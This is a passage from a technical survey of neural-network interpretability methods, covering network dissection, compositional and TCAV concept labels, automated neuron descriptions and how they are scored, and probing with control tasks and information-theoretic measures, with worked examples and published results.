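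Training had therefore matched named concepts to individual units far more often than chance would. This is consistent with the point by Elhage and colleagues that a layer with a ReLU has a privileged basis. The experiment also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how well units match concepts, since rotation changes the match but not the accuracy. In an AlexNet, batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, also sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%.

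However, about a fifth of the count remained after the rotation, so a match above 0.04 does not by itself show that a unit is special. The images that most strongly activated some rotated units were also misleading. For one rotated "head" unit, these images looked highly consistent, but the unit's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

Random directions are also a weak baseline, because a direction chosen to fit a concept may match it better than any single unit does. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, found evidence for this in the classifier VGG-16. They gave each class a vector based on how often each neuron was active for images of that class. Strongly activating the neuron with the highest weight in this vector left the probability of the class almost unchanged. Keeping only the neurons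 with high weights raised it by 0.19 on average. The second change affects many more neurons, but a randomly shuffled version of it had almost no effect, so the choice of neurons mattered.

### Logical combinations of concepts

No single concept accurately labels a polysemantic unit that responds to both cats and cars. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) allowed labels to be logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to test each one, so they used a beam search. The search starts from single concepts, adds further concepts to the best formulas, and keeps the ten with the highest IoU, repeating these steps until the formulas contain up to ten concepts.

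On the 512 units of the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was guaranteed, because the search can keep a shorter formula if the longer ones are worse. But some units also got more accurate labels. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula, which included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, scored 0.17. The unit detected sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best single-word label available.

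Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. To decide, they often had to look at the images as well as the formula. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails, but Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the formula alone looks like a random list.

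Combining concepts with OR raises the disjunction problem. The search selects "dog OR horse" over "dog" whenever that improves the overlap, and the unit's responses to horses then no longer count as errors. The resulting formula summarises when the unit fires, but this does not establish what the unit represents.

The method also works on text, with words and parts of speech in place of pixel labels. Mu and Andreas studied a network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fired mainly when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it made the output "contradiction" more likely. Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from it. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly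 output "contradiction".

In this language network, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. The concepts for the language task were mostly single words, so the neurons that matched them best were the ones relying on crude shortcuts. A close match with a simple concept can be a sign that a network is failing to capture the meaning of a sentence.

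Beam search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed the first practical algorithm that always finds it for formulas of limited length. With Broden's labels, beam search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Using the best formula raised the average IoU of these units only from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet, so low scores are mostly not due to the search.

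Some pairs of formulas had exactly the same score but different meanings. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so this was untested. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not exclude that case.

### Directions from a user's own examples

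Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) lets users define a concept through their own examples. A doctor can use it to test whether a classifier of eye scans relies on a particular kind of lesion, which they could not do with Broden. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV with the example of how much stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras.

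The user collects images of striped things and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The vector v perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector. For each zebra image, the method then calculates how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v:

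S = g · v

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. In a layer with two neurons, if g is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because S is positive, making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 images out of 100, the score is 0.8.

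Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random images each time. They keep the result only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the score expected if the concept had no consistent effect. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. Among the results that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture.

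The test guards against vectors that depend on a lucky choice of random images, but a result that passes can still be very weak. If the scores of 500 runs vary by about 0.1, an average of 0.52 is enough to pass. The score also depends only on whether S is positive, not on how large it is. The test also cannot detect a flaw in the user's own examples, because they stay the same in every run. If all the striped things are animals, the vector may partly stand for "animal". Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the examples.

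They also tested TCAV on networks where they could check its scores. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely followed this measure. By contrast, people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

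### When the best label does not fit

Network dissection always produces a best label, even for a unit that no label fits. The Broden dataset has no label for the corner of a room, so a unit that detects corners gets a low score or the name of something that often appears in corners. Zhou and colleagues note this problem and add that a unit specialised in the legs of wooden stools could score too low on "chair" to count as a detector. A low score can mean that the unit has no clear meaning or that the dataset lacks the right label.

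A high score is not conclusive either. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, studied a network trained only to tell bird species apart. On ADE20K, a standard collection of labelled scenes, one of the highest-scoring labels was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual cut-off. Pool tables play no part in the network's task, but the network still produced some response to these unfamiliar images, and the method assigned a label to it. A concept dataset therefore needs to contain the sorts of inputs the network was built for.

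In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that earlier labels, based on the highest activations, described only a small part of each unit's behaviour. They divided the activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each. In a classifier of places, with human labels, the lowest range had an average IoU of 0.219 and the highest only 0.070. But the labels for the lowest range were often uninformative defaults such as "building", which the search returns when it finds no real match. IoU values from different ranges are not comparable as measures of meaning, because a common concept that covers many pixels can overlap heavily with weak activity scattered over many images.

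### Labels made by models

Concept lists stayed short mainly because marking every pixel by hand is slow. Recent studies increasingly use segmentation models instead, which outline whatever a user names. La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on such outlines with labels based on human ones, using the same classifier and images. The average IoU was about the same, but the two methods sometimes gave the same unit different names. In the lower ranges of activation, 82% to 91% of the labels agreed, but in the highest range only 56% did. Many of the disagreements were between similar concepts, such as "CD player" and "video player", while others were errors, such as vertical tanks outlined as arcade machines.

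With models, researchers can fit the list of concepts to the task. For the bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin supplied names of species, colours, shapes and body parts. A hundred people rated the relevance of the resulting labels at 4.30 out of 5 on average, against 1.51 for labels from the ADE20K scenes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) still uses 143 concepts from Broden's vocabulary. It has one model find them in new images and another outline them, then removes each concept from the image to see how a classifier's prediction changes.

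SAE features can also serve as the units. *ConceptScope* (2025) tested how well SAE features from a vision model locate 150 categories in ADE20K images. It measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines results over many thresholds instead of relying on one. The features scored 0.399, while attention maps from two vision-language models given the category names scored 0.302 and 0.098. The study chose each feature's category on one set of images and scored it on another, which prevents lucky matches from inflating the result.

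### Protein models

Protein language models read a protein as a sequence of amino acids, much as other language models read text. Swiss-Prot, a curated database, records which stretches of a protein form binding sites and other structures, so it can be used as a concept dataset. Most studies use the F1 score, another way to combine specificity and sensitivity. If both scores count the same positions, an F1 of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of one third, which is much stricter than an IoU of 0.04.

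*InterPLM* (2024) found that SAE features from the protein model ESM-2 matched Swiss-Prot concepts better than the model's own neurons did. It counted a feature as a match only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. *ProtSAE* (2025) tries eight thresholds for each concept and keeps the one with the highest F1. Choosing the threshold this way raises scores even for features with no connection to the concept, unless researchers then score the features on new proteins.

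Such precautions matter more when there are many comparisons. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an SAE with 16,384 features for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Comparing these features with even 100 concepts gives more than 1.6 million pairs, some of which will match by accident.

Swiss-Prot contains only what biologists have found so far, and its gaps can instead lower scores. When a feature correctly picks out a binding site that is not yet in the database, its F1 falls if the scoring treats the missing annotation as evidence that the site is absent.

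## Describing a unit in words and scoring the description

A concept dataset can label a unit only with concepts that someone has included in the dataset. A language model can instead read the inputs that activate the unit and write a description, such as "names of pet animals". Researchers have produced descriptions of millions of units this way. That is too many to check by hand, so researchers also automate the checking by measuring how well each description predicts when its unit activates.

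### Simulating a neuron from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this approach to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
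2. Show these texts to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4 only the description and some other texts, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token. Researchers call this simulation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the four tokens of "My dog barked loudly" are 0, 4, 0 and 0. From the description "dogs", the simulator predicts 0, 8, 4 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.87. Halving every prediction would not change it, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their scale.

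Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random texts might not activate a given neuron at all. The team therefore scored each description on a mix of strongly activating and random texts, a method later papers call top-and-random sampling.

Most descriptions scored poorly. The average score for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores were lower in deeper layers and larger models. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that most of these were not very interesting. A low score can mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, or that no short description fits the neuron, perhaps because the neuron is polysemantic.

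Bills and colleagues found higher-scoring units by searching layer 10 for directions that are easy to describe. They had GPT-4 describe a random direction, adjusted the direction to better fit the activations simulated from that description, and repeated both steps. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718. But because the search optimised the score, the high average does not show that these directions are important to how the network works.

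SAE training does not optimise description scores, which makes a high score for an SAE feature more informative. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, compared 100 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations. The SAE features scored significantly higher on average.

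### Scoring with yes-or-no questions

Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed less compute-intensive tests for SAE features. An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so they reasoned that a good description should mainly predict whether the feature is active, not how strongly.

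In Paulo and colleagues' **detection** test, a language model reads the description and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In **fuzzing**, the model decides whether the tokens marked in each passage are the ones the description refers to. They also tested whether a description helps a language model predict the activating passages, and whether the description's embedding is closer to those passages than to others. All four tests concern what activates a feature, and they scored descriptions of a feature's effect on the output separately.

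Detection and fuzzing can give the same description different scores. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the", but only in legal documents, and the description is just "the word 'the'". This description helps the model recognise passages in which "the" is marked, as fuzzing requires, but it is almost useless for detection because nearly every passage contains "the". A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that the description names the right tokens but leaves out the context.

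The description also depends on which examples the describing model reads. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations, it tended to write specific descriptions that missed the feature's weaker activations. When they showed it examples from the whole range of activation strengths, its descriptions were sometimes too broad to be informative.

### The NeuronEval framework

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brought 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval. The framework represents the unit by a list *a* of its activations on a set of inputs, and the description by a list *c* of how well each input fits it. A function s(a, c) scores the description by comparing the two lists. In simulation, *c* contains the predicted activations and the function is correlation. In network dissection, *c* contains the pixel labels and the function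 is IoU.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the framework with a neuron that fires only on pets. The six input pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If 1 means active and 0 inactive, a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). For the description "dog", c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

Two common scores are recall and precision:

recall = (a · c) / Σa

precision = (a · c) / Σc

Recall, which Anthropic calls specificity, is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the description. Precision, which Anthropic calls sensitivity, is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. For "dog", a · c is 2. Three inputs activate the unit, so recall is 2/3, and two inputs fit the description, so precision is 2/2.

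| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", although "animal" is too broad. Precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the others.

One of the most common ways to check a description is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Zhou and colleagues used this check in their study of image classifiers. It measures only recall, so their raters could have approved "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs.

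### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues used these two kinds of mistake to test the scores. Both tests start with a correct description of a unit and make it worse, so a good score should fall. The missing-labels test randomly changes about half of the 1s in *c* to 0s, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which makes the description too broad.

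The tests covered simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and real units from vision and language models. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test. Five of the 18 scores passed.

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), F1, IoU |
| Failed the missing-labels test | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
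| Failed the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation, rank correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Inconclusive | WPMI (a measure of association), inverse AUPRC |

AUC is the chance that a random active input fits the description better than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. The inverse scores swap the roles of activations and labels.

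Most failures occur because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 10 inputs out of 10,000 and the description fits exactly those 10. If the extra-labels test adds 10 wrong labels, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999 and AUC to 0.9995, because the description is still right about almost all the inactive inputs. F1 doesn't count correctly labeled inactive inputs, so it falls from 1 to 0.67.

Top-and-random sampling, the method Bills and colleagues used, has a similar weakness. Correlation passes the extra-labels test on a representative sample of inputs but fails it on a top-and-random sample. Half of the top-and-random sample is inputs that strongly activate the unit, which an overly broad description still fits, and the few random inputs rarely include one that the description wrongly covers.

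The two tests are minimum requirements, and some scores that pass are better than others. Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known meanings, such as the output neurons of a classifier, to measure how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and IoU and 0.66 for correlation computed with top-and-random sampling. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but it depends heavily on a unit's average activation.

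Even the five reliable scores cannot solve the disjunction problem. If a unit fires on dogs and also on dim horses, all five scores would be higher for "dog or dim horse" than for "dog".

### False positives and false negatives

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether the highest-scoring descriptions from Bills and colleagues were accurate. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

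For each neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. A word or phrase that did not activate the neuron counted as a false positive. To find false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit its description, and its description covered 50% of the words that activated it, with an average F1 of 0.56. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions were informative, but they were far less accurate than one would expect from scores above 0.8. Among these 300 neurons, the original score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1). One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia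 and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how a description that is too broad can get a high score. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". In the original method, five of the ten scoring texts are chosen because they activate the neuron strongly, so those five contain "2000". The other five are random, and the mistake shows up only if at least one of them contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description can get a perfect score even though its precision is only 50%.

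Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether this covers pasta, mozzarella or both. Similarly, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not mean that the neuron fires on question marks. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases from their test sentences, but anyone using the description still has to guess. They suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might be better suited to describing neurons.

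### Different datasets, different descriptions

A description can fit every example the researchers checked and still fail on other kinds of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an earlier language model. In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

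The researchers collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons in each of four datasets. Two people independently looked for a pattern in these sets and in random sets of ten sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

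Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did (82%). Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset need not resemble those in another. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a single meaning.

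The same problem can arise when researchers apply descriptions from a public database to a specialised task. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) studied language models that were grading summaries and identified 140 SAE features that distinguished high-scoring summaries from low-scoring ones. It then looked up the features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions of SAE features. The largest identifiable group of descriptions was about numbers, and 36% concerned topics with no obvious connection to judging text. Only a few mentioned something like writing style or errors. The descriptions may have missed what these features do during grading, but the ones about numbers may be correct, since the models had to produce a numerical grade.

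### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAE features from untrained networks score much worse than those from trained ones, as they should if training gives a network its meaningful features. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing.

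In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The method did not give everything a high score, since scores fell close to chance when the researchers replaced the input with noise that gave a word no consistent vector. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

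The high scores may be correct, because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. An SAE can therefore find features that fire on a particular word, and such features are easy to describe. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature fired on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or shoes. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while most features in the random models continued to depend on one or a few tokens.

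Random weights can also preserve structure that is already in the input. If a vector x is the sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The result is again a sum of a few directions, with the same strengths. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks with ReLU can keep or even strengthen this sparse structure, but they leave open how much this explains their main result. They also stress that SAEs may still find more in trained networks than in random ones, but conclude that a high average score does not show that they do.

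In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues followed up by randomising the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they set each feature's initial direction at random and let it move only a limited distance during training. On average, descriptions of these features were 88% accurate at predicting whether a passage would activate the feature, compared with 90% for a normal SAE.

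This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the features could still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at a right angle to the starting point, whereas two random directions in such a large space usually have a similarity near 0. The encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also free to learn. In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

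### How far the scores depend on the procedure

Researchers often use average description scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on other choices. They varied the collection of text, the random selection of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions, using SAEs from two language models. Together, these choices explained more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the selection of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design for less than 7%. Design may have had a small effect partly because the three designs they compared were about equally good.

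They also measured whether individual features kept their scores, using the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that each feature always gets the same score. When they changed only the random selection of examples from the same collection, no method exceeded 0.35. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features from two selections overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Average scores barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at averages would not notice that individual scores were unstable.

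Rewording the descriptions in ways meant to keep their meaning had little effect on simulation and detection, where stability was between 0.82 and 0.93. For fuzzing, stability was only about 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection was the most stable method overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

The number of marked tokens can also reveal the answer in a fuzzing test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. In passages that activate a feature, the software marks only the tokens with fairly strong activations, an average of 1.9 per passage. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, 3.6 on average. This number is usually higher because the software also counts weak activations when setting it. A simple rule that was given this number and counted the marks was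 right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 new features, a version of the rule that had to work out the number from the unlabelled marks was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the accuracy of one of the language models, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed, so the rule's earlier success does not show that the language models were counting marks. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Still, because a rule can do so well without reading the description, 84% is not an impressive score on these tests, and Chen recommends always reporting the best score that such a rule can get.

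Simulation scores on top-and-random texts need a similar comparison. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues described, GPT-4's simulated activations correlated with the real ones at 0.160 on average. Predicting each text's true average activation for every token in it gave 0.288, even though this ignores differences between tokens in the same text. Much of a simulation score can therefore come from telling strongly activating texts from random ones, without identifying which words the neuron responds to.

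Chen then built a cleaner test for 49 GPT-2 features, using passages of ordinary web text cut at random points so that a token's position did not help predict the activation. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, predicted the activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right description and 0.013 when given another feature's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about when the features fire, but these models could predict only a modest part of the activity from them.

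## Reading properties from a layer with probes

A layer can carry information about a property even if no single neuron or SAE feature tracks it. To test for this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from all of the layer's activations.

### How a probe works

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a probe for truth. Researchers run a language model on many true and false statements and save the vector that one layer produces for each. They train the probe on some of these vectors, with the right answers as labels, and leave the language model unchanged. They then measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining statements. A linear probe calculates the probability that a statement is true as

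p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In a layer with two neurons, if w is (2, −1), b is −1 and x is (3, 1), the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and σ(4) is about 0.98.

Neuroscientists decode brain scans in much the same way, except that each point in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. A probe's high accuracy on new statements is evidence that the layer contains information about truth. *Understanding Large Language Models* goes further and concludes that the model's early and middle layers determine whether statements are true. A probe cannot show this, because it does not test whether the rest of the network uses the information, which is Harding's second criterion.

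*Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) formally defines what a successful probe establishes. A property is the set of all inputs that have it, so "dog" is the set of all possible pictures of dogs. A group of neurons denotes a property if a learner given only their activations can separate inputs in the set from other inputs with performance above some threshold. The definition allows one group to denote many properties, such as both "dog" and "dog or dim horse".

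Allen tried this on a network trained to predict which piece a chess player will move, and one of the properties was whether White had the more valuable pieces. A linear probe on all the neurons had an F1 score of 0.86, and probes on either of two single neurons did equally well. Allen concluded that each of these neurons denotes White's advantage with a threshold of 0.86. But White was ahead in 76% of the positions, so a probe that ignored the network and always predicted "yes" would score 2 × 0.76 / (1 + 0.76), which is also 0.86. More complex probes reached 81% accuracy, compared with 76% for always predicting "yes", so the network contained some information about the property, but the two neurons' scores are no evidence that either neuron carries that information. The definition is only useful if the threshold is higher than the score a probe could reach without the activations.

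### Control tasks

Much of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training, even when it easily beats guessing. To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained one to predict parts of speech from the representations in ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the accuracy on real parts of speech and the accuracy on random tags.

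| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because it makes the word itself easier to identify, and the word often determines its part of speech.

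Random tags are an imperfect control because they depend on the word, and the layer contains information about which word it is processing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test ranked it the most selective. Random tags also cannot reveal flaws in the real labels. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, a probe for truth may only be detecting length. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model saw test questions during training, therefore requires a second control, the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences alone.

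### Why mutual information cannot rank layers

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to penalising probes for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising facts about words. They argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the layer's vectors R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

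I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before seeing the vectors, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Any real probe leaves at least H(T | R) bits of uncertainty, so its result can only underestimate the information the vectors carry about T. On this view, researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is.

But Pimentel and colleagues also showed that mutual information is not useful for comparing layers. The network computes R from the sentence S, and computation cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle work out S from R, so the same rule gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S) and the two amounts are equal. Every layer that keeps sentences distinct therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar, truth or anything else as the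 original text, even if its weights are random.

The assumption that sentences stay distinct is plausible for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts lead to different internal states. An image classifier, however, might give two pictures the same vector. A later layer could then have less information than the input, though it can never have more.

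Pimentel and colleagues found a gap between this theory and what probes can extract when they compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. In six of the 11 languages, however, BERT appeared to contain less information than fastText. On their assumptions this is impossible, because BERT's vectors also identify the word being read. The probes had failed to extract all the information, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a proper measure of how easy information is to extract.

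### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed such a measure, called description length, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. She sends the first few without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. If the probe gives a label probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits. Before each new batch, they retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far. The description length is the total number of bits Alice sends.

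If ten words are each equally likely to be a noun or a verb, sending their labels without compression takes 10 bits. If Alice sends two labels this way and the probe then gives each of the other eight correct labels a probability of 80%, those eight take about 0.32 bits each, and the total is 2 + 8 × 0.32, or about 4.6 bits. A probe that needed hundreds of examples to become accurate would save no bits here. The measure therefore gives better scores to layers from which a probe can learn the property with few examples.

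Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, presumably because a word's real tag sometimes changes with context and its random tag never does. Description length still separated the two tasks clearly. It was also more stable than accuracy: layer 1 always had a shorter description than layer 2, while the layer with the higher accuracy varied with the probe's random seed.

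Description length also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones, accuracy in layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

### Usable information

Another approach is to change the definition of information. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

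I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

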